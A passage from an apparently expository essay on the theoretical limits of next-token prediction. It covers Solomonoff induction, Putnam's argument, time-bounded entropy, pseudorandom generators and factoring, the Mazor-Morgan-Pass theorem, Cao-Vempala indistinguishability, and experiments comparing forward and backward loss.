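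The bound doesn't determine when the predictor incurs its excess loss. With the same numbers, the expected excess can reach 0.1 bits per token on ten billion of the ten trillion tokens, or one in a thousand. If some regularity in the source first matters after the ten-trillionth token, the predictor may not yet have incurred the excess loss from learning it.

The predictor's probabilities also converge to the true ones with probability 1. This follows from Solomonoff's 1978 theorem, given by Rathmanner and Hutter in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), that the expected sum of the squared differences between them is finite. Convergence with probability 1 allows exceptions, and *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* (2020) describes a version of the mixture that predicts badly on one sequence, even though that sequence passes every computable test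 of being a typical product of its source. The bound on total loss still holds for that sequence, since it allows later gains to offset losses.

The derivation doesn't require $\mu_i$ to be the true distribution, which matters because it is unclear whether text has one. The bound applies to any program that makes predictions. For example, a training procedure might read text in order, use a neural network to predict each token from the ones before it, and update the network as it goes. If the procedure's code fits in a megabyte, or 8 million bits, the Solomonoff predictor's average loss over ten trillion tokens is at most about a millionth of a bit per token higher than the procedure's, whatever the text. The trained parameters don't count toward the program's length because the program computes them from the text.

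These lengths depend on the programming language. Switching languages changes every $K$ by at most the length of a translator between the two, which for ordinary languages is small compared with ten trillion tokens. But the theory also allows languages in which every program for English-like text is astronomically long. Young (2026) notes in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a poor enough choice of language can make the error bounds arbitrarily large.

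### Separate documents

Language models usually train on a collection of documents in no special order, not on one endless text. Young adapts the Solomonoff predictor to this case with a theorem that de Finetti published in 1931. Suppose that someone's probabilities for an endless series of texts don't depend on their order. The theorem shows that this person predicts exactly like someone who believes that one unknown distribution generates every text independently, and who has spread initial weights over the candidate distributions. De Finetti held that objective probability does not exist, and his theorem shows how a person can reason as if there were a true distribution without believing in one.

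In Young's version, the total excess loss over a data set is at most $\log_2(1/w)$, where $w$ is the initial weight of the process that generated the documents. The average excess per document therefore goes to zero as the collection grows. If the total excess is a billion bits over ten billion documents, the average is 0.1 bits per document.

### Approximating the ideal

The Solomonoff predictor is not computable. Calculating the mixture exactly would require knowing which of infinitely many programs will keep producing text, and no program can decide that in general. Running more programs for longer gives estimates of the next-token probabilities that converge, but Sterkenburg explains that a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one.

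A predictor that is close to the ideal on average can do much worse on a particular source. Li and Teng consider a predictor whose total excess over the mixture is at most $\eta$ bits on average, for texts drawn from the mixture itself. On a source with complexity $K$, its total excess can be of order $\eta \cdot 2^K$. For example, a predictor might match the mixture except after one beginning, to which the mixture gives a tiny probability $q$, and replace the next $N$ binary predictions there with coin tosses. This adds at most $qN$ bits to the average excess under the mixture, because that beginning is so rare. But on a source that always begins that way, the excess from all $N$ predictions counts in full. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $K = 30$, the total excess can be on the order of a million bits.

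Averaged over all sources by their weights, the extra error is only of order $\eta$. So a predictor could be very close to the ideal on average and still be terrible at predicting English, which has only a minute share of the weight. Sterkenburg doubts that "approximating Solomonoff" describes a real method, since any computable predictor counts as an approximation under some choice of programming language.

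### A sequence that defeats any given program

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that no program can match the Solomonoff predictor. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, an attempt to define how strongly any evidence supports any prediction. Putnam argued that an adequate method should be computable and should eventually pick up every pattern that a program can generate, and he showed that no method can meet both requirements. In Sterkenburg's simplified version, the proof constructs a sequence of 0s and 1s as follows.

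1. Take any computable predictor and run it on the empty text.
2. Write down a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. If both symbols have exactly 1/2, write 0.
3. Run the predictor on everything written so far and return to step 2.

The predictor loses at least 1 bit on every symbol, so it does no better than someone who expects coin tosses. Yet the sequence involves no chance. A program produces it by running the predictor and writing the symbol that the predictor does not favour, and another predictor that contains this program has no loss at all. The first predictor therefore has an excess of at least 1 bit per symbol forever, while the Solomonoff predictor's total excess on the same sequence is finite. (If a program can calculate the probabilities only approximately, it can still always choose a symbol whose probability is at most a hair above 1/2.)

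For example, the learner from the table starts by giving both symbols a probability of 1/2, so the first symbol is 0. It then gives 1 a probability of 3/4, so the second symbol is also 0. The repetition rules out the alternating regime and leaves only coin tosses. From then on the learner gives both symbols 1/2, and each tie adds another 0. The sequence that defeats this learner is therefore 000000…, which is easy to predict.

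We could add "always 0" to the learner's list as a third candidate and give all three equal weights. The new learner soon predicts 000000… well, but it starts by giving 0 a probability of 2/3, so the construction starts with 1. The learner then gives 0 a probability of 3/4, so the construction adds another 1. Only the coin is left, and the sequence continues as 11000000…. However many candidates we add, the learner fails on some other sequence as long as the learner remains computable.

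In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg worked out how complex a good general predictor has to be. He observes that the construction adds only a few fixed instructions to the predictor's own program, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor it defeats. A predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to $n$ bits, meaning that it makes only finitely many mistakes on each, must therefore have a program of roughly $n$ bits or more.

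Legg also shows that about $n$ bits are enough. His predictor stores the number of programs of up to $n$ bits that produce endless output. It runs all programs of that length in parallel until that many have produced enough symbols, then follows one that agrees with the text so far. General predictors therefore exist up to any level of complexity, but each is about as complex as the hardest sequences it can learn. Beyond some level, a given formal system cannot prove that any particular program is such a predictor. For reasonable choices, Legg puts that level at around 1,000 bits.

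### Measuring the gap by dimension

The gap between the Solomonoff predictor and computable predictors also has a geometric description. Suppose a gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each binary symbol at fair odds, dividing the money according to a predictor's probabilities. After $n$ symbols, the gambler has $2^n$ times the probability that the predictor gave to the whole sequence, and so is ahead exactly when the predictor's total loss is below $n$ bits. One can define the dimension of a set of sequences by how fast a single gambler's money can grow on all of them, where faster growth means a lower dimension.

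Fortnow and Lutz report in *Prediction and Dimension* (2003) that Hitchcock proved in *Fractal dimension and logarithmic loss unpredictability* (2003) that log loss completely characterises this dimension for gamblers limited to polynomial time. Roughly, the dimension is the lowest loss per symbol that one predictor in the class can achieve on every sequence in the set. The conversion between bets and probabilities also works without the time limit. For computable predictors, the set of all computable binary sequences has dimension 1, because every such predictor loses at least 1 bit per symbol on the sequence constructed against it. Allowing the Solomonoff predictor lowers the dimension to 0.

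### Whether human text could defeat a program

Every computable source has a program that predicts it optimally, but no single program is optimal for all of them. If human text is one such source, then some program predicts it optimally. Putnam's argument doesn't affect this, because it rules out only a computable method that could learn any computable source with no assumptions about what it will encounter.

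People could write text that is hard for a particular program to predict. For example, someone with a laptop could run a small published language model, write down an unlikely word at every step and post the result online. Nobody could do this with a predictor that needed $2 \times 10^{90}$ runs per word. Legg shows that sequences that only complex predictors can learn necessarily take a lot of computation to produce. One short, fixed predictor learns every sequence whose $n$th symbol some program can produce within $2^n$ steps, for all large $n$. It runs all programs of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each, finds one whose output matches the text so far and predicts the symbol that program outputs next. The same is true if a faster-growing computable function replaces $2^n$. People don't spend twice as long on each word as on the previous one, so human text is unlikely to be hard in this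 way.

Legg's theorem covers only deterministic sequences, but a similar restriction works for random sources. One can limit the mixture to programs that calculate their probabilities within a fixed number of steps per token, and cut off any program that exceeds the limit. This makes the mixture computable, and its excess loss still has the same kind of bound for every source those programs describe. The sequence that defeats this mixture takes too long to generate to be one of those sources.

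One can restrict the statistics of the source instead of its running time. A source is stationary and ergodic if its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time and the frequencies within one long sequence approach its probabilities. *Experimental Investigation of Forecasting Methods Based on Universal Measures* (2011) uses an explicitly defined predictor, due to Boris Ryabko, that combines predictors with different lengths of memory. Its average excess loss goes to zero for every stationary and ergodic source with a finite alphabet. *Universal Coding and Prediction on Ergodic Martin-Löf Random Points* (2020) proves a similar result for prediction by partial matching, a method long used in text compression programs. But these guarantees only hold in the limit, and they don't bound the total excess loss by $K$ bits. Human text also seems unlikely to be stationary, because languages change.

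Sterkenburg concludes that Putnam's argument stands, and that every learning method people can run depends on restrictive assumptions about its data. The time limit and stationarity are two such assumptions. I find the time limit far more plausible for text, though it puts no bound on how long the learning would take.

### What computability adds to the entropy

The idea that text comes from a computable source is an assumption. Sterkenburg connects it with the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that nature does nothing a program couldn't compute, and calls this hard to evaluate. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature is not, as far as he knows, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are".

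For documents of limited length, the assumption makes almost no difference. A program can contain a table with the probability of every possible document. If no program can calculate some of the true probabilities exactly, the table can hold rounded values. For instance, rounding the bias of a nearly fair coin to ten decimal places adds less than $10^{-20}$ bits per toss. So some program always comes as close to the entropy as we like.

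Such a table would be useless for learning because, with 50,000 possible tokens and documents of 1,000 tokens, it would have about $10^{4{,}699}$ entries. Unless a much shorter program gives nearly the same probabilities, $K$ is so large that the bound is uninformative for any amount of text people could write. Even with $K = 10^{15}$ bits, the bound over ten trillion tokens would be 100 bits per token, whereas a predictor that assigns equal probability to all 50,000 tokens loses only 15.6. Nobody knows the value of $K$ for human text.

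If text has a definite distribution that a program can calculate, a computable predictor can achieve a loss equal to the irreducible entropy. A predictor that has to learn the distribution incurs a one-off extra loss, which is small per token only if the distribution can be calculated by a program much shorter than the text available to learn from.

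## The best predictor under a limit on computation

If a program can calculate the true probabilities of text, the loss of the best computable predictor reaches the entropy, but that predictor may need $2 \times 10^{90}$ runs per word. A real predictor has to produce its prediction much sooner. Its loss can stay above the entropy even if it contains a perfect description of the source, because it can't finish the calculation in time. The size of the gap depends on the limit, and "the best predictor under a limit on computation" has no definite meaning until someone states what the limit covers.

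### What the limit has to cover

Each line of a long list might give a number and then its two prime factors, such as "8633 = 89 × 97". A predictor that can try a million divisors before each token will find the factors whenever the smaller one has at most six digits. If both primes are longer than that, it needs more time or a better method.

A program that already contains the answers needs hardly any time. If the list has a million lines and the factors have 300 digits, one factor takes about 1,000 bits to store, so a 125-megabyte table can hold one for every line. The program looks up that factor, divides to get the other, and predicts both with no loss, without factoring anything. A limit on time therefore also needs a limit on the program's size, because otherwise a table will count as the best predictor of any finite text.

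Limits on a program's running time and size don't restrict how the program is found. Suppose that each line of another text has 1,000 random bits followed by one more bit, which records whether the number of 1s at certain positions is odd or even. The positions are the same in every line, but the text never lists them. A program that stores the positions, which takes 1,000 bits, can compute the last bit of each line almost instantly. If the writer flips that bit at random in one line out of ten, the program's average loss on it is 0.47 bits, which equals the bit's entropy.

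A learner has to find the positions from the lines. Without the flips, this means solving a system of linear equations, and slightly more than 1,000 lines are enough. With the flips, about 2,000 lines still contain enough information to identify the positions, but nobody knows a feasible way to find them. A learner that doesn't find them loses a full bit each time. The amount of data also matters, because even a learner with unlimited time could not determine the positions from 500 lines.

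Cryptographers call this problem learning parity with noise. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) uses its presumed hardness to prove a limit on training. The theorem covers polynomial-time learners, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It compares a learner's error with that of the best predictor in a class of simple next-token predictors, none of which has to fit the source exactly. If the parity problem is as hard as cryptographers assume, no polynomial-time learner can always keep its error within a fixed multiple of the best predictor's as the problem grows.

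For some sources, a small finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of internal states) can determine exactly which symbols may come next. *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time learner can reliably do even slightly better than guessing on every such source, even if the learner produces a neural network instead of an automaton. So the best predictor within given limits on time and size may be one that no feasible training would find.

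### Time-bounded entropy

Information theory in its usual form ignores all of these limits. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an opponent's encrypted messages. In the standard sense the messages carry a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, but someone who can't break the cipher can't use it. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors and define the entropy of $Y$ given $X$ as the lowest average loss within that family:

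$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[X](Y)\right].$$

The usable information in $X$ is how much seeing $X$ lowers this loss. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which applies the measure, points out that decrypting a message increases its usable information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, the measure reduces to ordinary mutual information, which no processing of the message can increase.

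Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build the limit on time into the definition and also charge for the program's length. They consider programs $P$ that can do two things within $T(n)$ steps: calculate the probability of any given string of $n$ bits, and produce a random string with those probabilities. For a source $X$, let $P^*$ be the program that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right],$$

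where $|P|$ is the program's length in bits. The time-bounded entropy $H_T(X)$ is the second term for $P^*$, meaning the average loss that remains for the program with the shortest total description. Finzi and colleagues call the first term, $|P^*|$, the epiplexity, and use it to measure how much structure a limited observer can extract from the data.

In their applications $X$ is a whole data set, so the amount of data affects which program is best. Suppose only two programs run within the time limit. Program A is 1,000 bits long and has a loss of 1 bit per symbol, while program B is 50,000 bits long and has a loss of 0.9 bits per symbol.

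| Symbols in the data set | Total description with A (bits) | Total description with B (bits) | Time-bounded entropy per symbol (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 101,000 | 140,000 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 950,000 | 0.9 |

On the smaller data set, program B has the lower loss but doesn't save enough bits to make up for its length. So time-bounded entropy is not always the lowest loss a program can reach in the time allowed. Counting length also rules out the table of prime factors, since storing a factor takes as many bits as the table saves.

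The program can either store a trained network's parameters or contain the much shorter code that trains the network. A billion parameters of 16 bits each add 16 billion bits to the program's length. If the program trains the network instead, the training has to fit inside the time limit. Finzi and colleagues estimate that training and prediction together take $6ND + 2N\mathcal{D}$ operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $\mathcal{D}$ the number of tokens to predict. With a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, training takes $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations, and predicting a billion further tokens adds only $2 \times 10^{18}$. The program also needs a description of its training text, which their coding method makes much shorter than the text itself.

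### A million bits from a short seed

Time-bounded entropy can be thousands of times larger than ordinary entropy. The clearest case is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that looks random. Formally, a function $G$ from $k$ bits to $n$ bits is a pseudorandom generator if it runs in polynomial time and every polynomial-time test $D$ with output 0 or 1 satisfies

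$$\left|\Pr\left[D(G(s)) = 1\right] - \Pr\left[D(u) = 1\right]\right| \le \varepsilon(k).$$

Here $s$ is a random seed, $u$ is a string of $n$ coin tosses, and $\varepsilon(k)$ is negligible, meaning it eventually falls below $1/k^c$ for every constant $c$. Software routinely uses functions meant to behave like this. For example, the numerical library JAX makes random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

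Suppose such a generator makes a million-bit text from a random 256-bit seed. There are at most $2^{256}$ possible texts, so the entropy of the whole text is at most 256 bits. A predictor with unlimited time can bring its expected total loss down to this entropy by trying every seed, like the program that tried every sequence of 300 coin tosses. After roughly 256 bits, usually only one seed still fits the text, and the predictor has no further loss. Trying every seed takes about $10^{77}$ runs of the generator.

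Finzi and colleagues prove that for programs limited to polynomial time, the entropy of such a text is nearly the full length:

$$n - 2 - n\,\varepsilon(k) \;<\; H_{\text{Poly}}(G(s)) \;\le\; n + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant. If no permitted test had an advantage above one in a billion against this generator, the lower bound would be 999,997.999 bits. The best permitted program does essentially no better than one that expects a coin toss every time, and at least 999,700 bits of its loss are excess.

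A short, fast program can still *produce* any one of these texts by storing its 256-bit seed and running the generator. But a predictor that stores one seed does well on only one text in $2^{256}$. Prediction is hard because the predictor doesn't have the right seed, and a predictor given that seed could predict all million bits exactly.

The definition of a pseudorandom generator refers to tests, but Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that it is equivalent to a statement about prediction: no polynomial-time predictor can guess the next bit with more than a negligible advantage over chance. One direction is easy. If a predictor guesses some bit of the generator's output correctly 51 percent of the time, then checking whether its guess is right is already a test, because the guess would be right only 50 percent of the time on coin tosses. (In terms of log loss, being right 51 percent of the time saves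 a mere 0.0003 bits.)

For the other direction, suppose a test outputs 1 on 60 percent of the generator's strings and on 50 percent of random ones. Replacing a million coin tosses with the generator's bits, one at a time from the left, raises the test's rate of outputting 1 from 50 to 60 percent, so the replacement at some position raises it by at least one ten-millionth. A predictor for that position takes the generator's earlier bits, guesses the next bit with a coin toss, fills the remaining places with more coin tosses and runs the test. It keeps the guess if the test outputs 1 and reverses it otherwise. Its prediction is correct with probability at least 0.5000001.

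That edge is too small to be useful in practice, but it is large in the formal sense because it equals the test's advantage divided by the length of the string. Any efficient way of telling the text from coin tosses therefore gives an efficient way of predicting some part of the text.

### Why writing can be easier than predicting

Nobody writes a million pseudorandom bits to communicate something, but the list of products and prime factors poses the same difficulty in readable text. Cao and Vempala consider documents of the form "The prime factors of $m$ are $p_1 \times p_2$", with large random primes. A program can write such a document in polynomial time by drawing random numbers until two pass a primality test, multiplying them, and putting the product first. To predict the factors, a next-token predictor has to factor the product, which the program never had to do.

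The entropy of a line is the same whether the primes or their product come first. Two random 500-digit primes have about 3,300 bits of entropy between them. The product adds nothing after the primes because it follows by multiplication, and the primes add nothing after the product because a number has only one prime factorisation. A predictor with unlimited time therefore has a total loss of about 3,300 bits in either order.

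The order matters a great deal for an efficient predictor, which can multiply if the primes come first. If the product comes first, the predictor also loses something on the smaller prime, and all of that loss is excess. It would lose 1,661 bits if it treated the prime's 500 digits as random. However, a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1996 efficiently recovers a prime factor from the product and the first half of the factor's digits. The predictor has seen that half by the middle of the prime, so it need not lose more than about 830 bits. It can then find the larger prime by division.

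How much loss the hardness of factoring guarantees is a different matter. Cao and Vempala assume that for large enough primes, no polynomial-time algorithm finds the factors of a random product more than 1 percent of the time. A predictor that gives the correct factors a probability $q$ would find them with that probability if someone let it write the rest of the line. So $q$ can average at most 0.01, and because $-\log_2$ is a convex function,

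$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 q] \;\ge\; -\log_2 \mathbb{E}[q] \;\ge\; \log_2 100 \approx 6.6 \text{ bits}.$$

This is far less than 830 bits, and the assumption alone doesn't show where the best efficient predictor falls between the two figures. Finzi and colleagues prove a similar bound for one-way permutations, which are rearrangements of the $n$-bit strings that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Putting the output before the input raises the total time-bounded entropy by an amount that grows faster than any multiple of $\log n$.

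Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and a large enough quantum computer could do it in polynomial time. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer used Claude in September to help factor a 270-digit number by coordinating computing power, not by finding a new algorithm. Rumours of a fast algorithm followed in November, but The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation of one. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They haven't published the methods or named the affected problems, but they say the weaknesses don't affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics. If factoring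 turned out to be easy, the list of primes would no longer be an example of hard prediction, and the example would need a different function that is hard to reverse.

More generally, prediction can be harder than writing because each next-token probability sums over all the ways the text so far could continue or could have come about, while a writer has to follow only one. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) studies this for texts that must satisfy a condition, such as never containing the word "bad". Suppose a model begins a two-word text with "A" or "B" equally often, and that "bad" follows "A" 90 percent of the time and "B" 10 percent of the time. Only one in ten of the texts without "bad" begins with "A", so a predictor of these texts must give "A" a probability of 0.1, which requires looking ahead to the second word. A predictor that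 only forbids "bad" at the second word will still give "A" a probability of 0.5.

Looking ahead is easy with two words, but Kim and colleagues prove that it can be infeasible for longer texts if P ≠ NP (roughly, if some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find). In their construction, a simple model generates a hard puzzle and a proposed solution, and an efficient check discards the texts whose solution is wrong. A polynomial-time predictor that matched the remaining texts exactly would give a puzzle positive probability only if the puzzle had a solution. It could therefore be used to decide in polynomial time which puzzles are solvable, contradicting P ≠ NP.

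This rules out an exact match, but not a predictor with a tiny excess loss. For example, a predictor that gives unsolvable puzzles a very small probability isn't exact, but its loss is barely higher. Even if P ≠ NP, puzzles might be hard only in rare cases that barely affect the average loss. The average excess loss can be large only if hard cases are typical, as they are with one-way functions.

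### The theorem of Mazor, Morgan and Pass

A function $f$ is one-way if a program can compute it in polynomial time but no polynomial-time program can invert it on typical inputs. More exactly, an inverter receives $f(x)$ for a random $n$-bit string $x$ and succeeds if it finds any input with the same output, and every polynomial-time inverter must have a negligible chance of success. If this holds only for infinitely many lengths $n$, and not for all sufficiently large ones, the function is infinitely-often one-way. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

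One-way functions exist exactly when pseudorandom generators do. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, use this to compare prediction with compression. An efficient predictor always gives an efficient compressor through arithmetic coding, a standard method that encodes a text $x$ in at most $-\log_2 q(x) + 2$ bits. They ask whether an efficient compressor also gives an efficient predictor.

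Their counterexample is a source that draws a random $n$-bit seed $x$, writes the $2n$ bits that a pseudorandom generator makes from it, and then writes $x$ itself. The entropy is $n$ bits. An optimal compressor deletes everything except the last $n$ bits, and the decompressor runs the generator on those to restore the rest. A next-token predictor has no such option, because it has to predict the $2n$ pseudorandom bits before the seed appears. Mazor and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, then for every $\epsilon > 0$ and every efficient predictor $q$,

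$$\text{excess loss of } q \;\ge\; (1 - \epsilon)\,n \quad \text{for all sufficiently large } n.$$

The text is $3n$ bits long, so the excess averages at least close to a third of a bit for each bit of text, however long the text is. If only infinitely-often one-way functions exist, the bound holds for infinitely many lengths.

The proof uses a predictor that beats the bound to build a test that the generator fails but should pass. Take $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $n = 1{,}000$, and suppose a predictor's excess loss is below 900 bits. The pseudorandom part has at most 1,000 bits of entropy, so the predictor's average loss on it is less than 1,900 bits. The test runs the predictor on a 2,000-bit string and outputs 1 if the loss is at most 1,995 bits.

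- On coin tosses, the test outputs 1 at most 3.1 percent of the time. The probabilities that the predictor gives to all $2^{2000}$ strings add up to 1, so at most one string in 32 can have a probability 32 times the average.
- On the generator's output, it outputs 1 at least 4.7 percent of the time. If it did so less often, the average loss would be more than 1,900 bits.

A difference of this size persists as $n$ grows, so the test distinguishes the generator's output from coin tosses, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom generator. The argument uses only the predictor's probabilities, so it applies to any efficient program, including a neural network.

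Writing the seed first would remove the difficulty, because an efficient predictor would lose $n$ bits on the seed and could then run the generator itself. Mazor and colleagues also find that a compressor can give a predictor only if it is monotone, meaning that it keeps texts in dictionary order. All texts with the same beginning then occupy one continuous stretch of codes. A program can find the two ends by repeated halving, get the probability of the beginning from the stretch's width, and divide two such probabilities to predict the next token. The compressor that keeps only the seed scrambles dictionary order, so this method fails on it.

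Their source also shows that time-bounded entropy can be lower than the loss any efficient next-token predictor can achieve. To meet the definition, a program only has to compute the probability of a complete string and sample one. A short program can do both for this source. It samples by drawing a seed and running the generator, and it computes a string's probability by checking whether the last $n$ bits generate the first $2n$. The time-bounded entropy of the source is therefore about $n$ bits, while every efficient next-token predictor has a total loss of nearly $2n$ bits or more. A cryptographic quantity called next-bit pseudoentropy fits next-token prediction better. It measures how random each bit looks to an efficient observer who has the earlier bits, and apart from vanishingly small terms it equals the lowest total loss of any efficient next-bit predictor.

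In the other direction, Mazor and colleagues show that if infinitely-often one-way functions do *not* exist, then an efficient compressor, monotone or not, whose average length is within $\delta$ bits of the entropy does yield an efficient predictor. The construction feeds random bits to the decompressor, which turns them into random texts with nearly the right probabilities. Predicting the next bit of a given text requires finding which random bits lead to texts that begin the same way. This means inverting a function, which can be done efficiently if one-way functions don't exist. Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby proved in 1989 that such an inverter is enough to closely approximate the next-bit probabilities of any source that a program can sample efficiently.

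The approximation is in statistical distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For any constant $c$, the new predictor can be made to differ by less than $1/n^c$ from a predictor whose excess loss is at most $\delta$. This is slightly weaker than a guarantee about log loss. If a predictor gives probability zero to a text that occurs one time in a million, its statistical distance from the best predictor may be only a millionth, but its average loss is infinite. Mixing in a small share of coin tossing makes the loss finite, and also makes the excess loss small if the compressor is exactly optimal.

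### What the theorem leaves open

The existence of one-way functions is an assumption, and Mazor and colleagues prove what follows if it holds and what follows if it fails. Both results are about families of sources whose texts get longer without limit. "For all sufficiently large $n$" doesn't specify how large, so the theorem has no consequence for 256-bit seeds in particular. Trying all $2^{256}$ seeds takes a fixed number of runs, and in a theory of growing lengths any fixed number counts as feasible. Any conclusion about a real generator with a 256-bit seed requires the assumption that this particular generator resists every attack that takes at most a stated number of steps.

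The theorem also does not apply to a single corpus, because a fast program can memorise it. The theorem rules out predictors whose size and running time grow only polynomially while the number of possible seeds grows exponentially.

In that setting, Mazor and colleagues let the predictor use a different extra string for each length $n$. The string can be found by any means, as long as its size is polynomial, so it can include trained parameters. No amount of training would therefore give an efficient network a small excess loss on their source, whereas unlimited training would completely solve the parity example.

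Polynomial time is also a loose limit, since it allows running times proportional to $n^{50}$, which are impractical. Finzi and colleagues suggest that finer distinctions may matter more for actual networks, such as whether a task takes quadratic time or a higher power of the length. Cryptographers have built functions with smaller gaps of this kind between the time needed to compute them and the time needed to invert them. Real predictors could therefore have excess loss on computations far more ordinary than those the theorem relies on, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do.

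### Being indistinguishable to limited tests

Efficient predictors can't always come close to the entropy, so a weaker goal is a predictor whose text looks real. Cao and Vempala define this goal using tests that examine a limited stretch of text. Each test takes the beginning of a real document and the next $k$ tokens, which come from either that document or the predictor, and outputs 0 or 1. For example, a test might output 1 if the $k$ tokens contain a grammatical error or a false step in a calculation. A test's advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 for the predictor's tokens and for the real ones, averaged over all positions. A predictor is $\epsilon$-indistinguishable from real text if no test within given limits on size and running time has an advantage above $\epsilon$.

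A low excess loss guarantees this. If the total excess over a document of $n$ tokens is $D_{\text{KL}}$ nats, the advantage of any test is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{2n}\, D_{\text{KL}}}.$$

For example, an excess of 0.0002 nats per token limits the advantage of any 100-token test to 0.1, even if the test has unlimited computing time.

Cao and Vempala's main theorem relies on a boosting step, which uses a successful test to improve the predictor, and doesn't require the excess loss to be low. For a test with advantage $\alpha$, the step divides the text into blocks of $k$ tokens, multiplies the predictor's probability for each block that the test flags by $e^{-\alpha}$, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the test flags 30 percent of the predictor's blocks but only 10 percent of real ones. After one step with $\alpha = 0.2$, the test flags about 26 percent of the predictor's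 blocks, and the predictor's average loss has fallen by 0.05 bits per block. In general, Cao and Vempala prove that, for some choice of where the blocks start, the step reduces the loss by at least $\alpha^2/4k$ nats per token.

The loss can't fall forever, because a predictor that starts with equal probabilities for all tokens in a vocabulary $\Sigma$ has an excess loss of at most $\ln|\Sigma|$ nats per token. It can therefore take at most $4k \ln|\Sigma|/\epsilon^2$ steps using tests with an advantage above $\epsilon$. For binary tokens, $k = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is about 2,800 steps.

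Comparing the lowest losses at two network sizes can rule out a successful test without anyone having to find one. Cao and Vempala show that boosting a recurrent neural network, which reads one token at a time and keeps an internal state, makes it only a little larger. Suppose the lowest loss at one size is hardly above the lowest loss at a slightly larger size. Then no permitted test has an advantage above $\epsilon$ against the best network at the smaller size, because boosting with that test would have produced a better network within the larger size. A large drop in loss can happen at only a limited number of sizes, so if one picks the starting size at random from a wide enough range, trying two sizes is enough with a probability of at least 90 percent. The argument assumes that training finds the lowest loss at each size, which gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't guarantee.

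For tests of size at most $\ell$, and a vocabulary of fixed size, the resulting network has a size of order

$$\frac{k^2}{\epsilon^4}\,(\ell + k),$$

regardless of how long the documents are. With $k = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is a million times $\ell + 10$, up to a constant factor. Its running time is another matter. If $\tau$ is the time limit for the tests, the bound on the network's time is

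$$\tau \cdot (k\,2^k)^{O(k/\epsilon^2)}.$$

The cause is again the need to look ahead, as in the texts without "bad". Boosting changes the probabilities of whole blocks, and the network has to go through every possible block to get the next token's probability from them. With binary tokens and $k = 10$, each boosting step multiplies the running time by about 10,000, so 2,800 steps would multiply it by more than $10^{11{,}000}$.

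Cao and Vempala think that some sources require exponential time, and their example is again factoring. A small test can multiply the proposed factors, check that they are prime and compare the product with the original number. A predictor that passes this test after reading only the number must be able to factor it. Their theorem therefore guarantees a predictor of moderate size that passes all the tests, but not one that does so in a reasonable time.

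A predictor can also pass the tests and still have a high excess loss. In the earlier example of a million bits generated from a 256-bit seed, suppose a predictor gives every bit a probability of 1/2. No efficient test can distinguish bits sampled from this predictor from the generator's next bits, even given the real text up to that point, but nearly all of the predictor's million bits of loss are excess.

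If the text later reveals the seed, a test whose window includes the seed can run the generator and compare the result with the earlier bits. A predictor that picks the seed at random will fail this test almost every time. To pass, it would have to recover a seed from the generator's output, which no efficient program can do if the generator is pseudorandom.

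## Experiments on what limited predictors miss

Nobody can calculate a model's excess loss on ordinary text, because its entropy is unknown. Experimenters instead make artificial texts whose entropy they can calculate, or compare two losses that would be equal for a perfect predictor. If those two losses differ, at least one of them includes excess loss.

### Predicting text backwards

Multiplying next-token probabilities gives the probability of a passage, and so does multiplying previous-token probabilities from the last token back to the first. A predictor that uses the true probabilities therefore has the same total loss in both directions, whatever the true distribution is.

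A perfect predictor's total loss on a text has to be the same forwards and backwards, but its loss on each token can differ. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) gives the example of the 81 products of two digits from 1 to 9, written like 3 × 4 = 12. Forwards, the loss is 3.17 bits on the 3, 3.17 bits on the 4 and zero on the 12. Backwards, it is 4.34 bits on the 12, 2 bits on the 4 (because four pairs of digits multiply to 12) and zero on the 3. The total is 6.34 bits in both directions.

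In 1951, Claude Shannon asked people to guess the letters of a text both forwards and backwards. Guessing backwards seemed much harder to them, but their scores were only slightly worse. Papadopoulos and colleagues repeated the comparison with neural networks. They trained pairs of models on the same web text, in windows of 256 tokens. The models in each pair had identical settings, but one received the tokens in reverse order.

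| Parameters | Extra loss backwards, English | Extra loss backwards, French |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 million | −0.33% | 0.15% |
| 13.7 million | 0.10% | 0.63% |
| 22 million | 0.11% | 1.49% |
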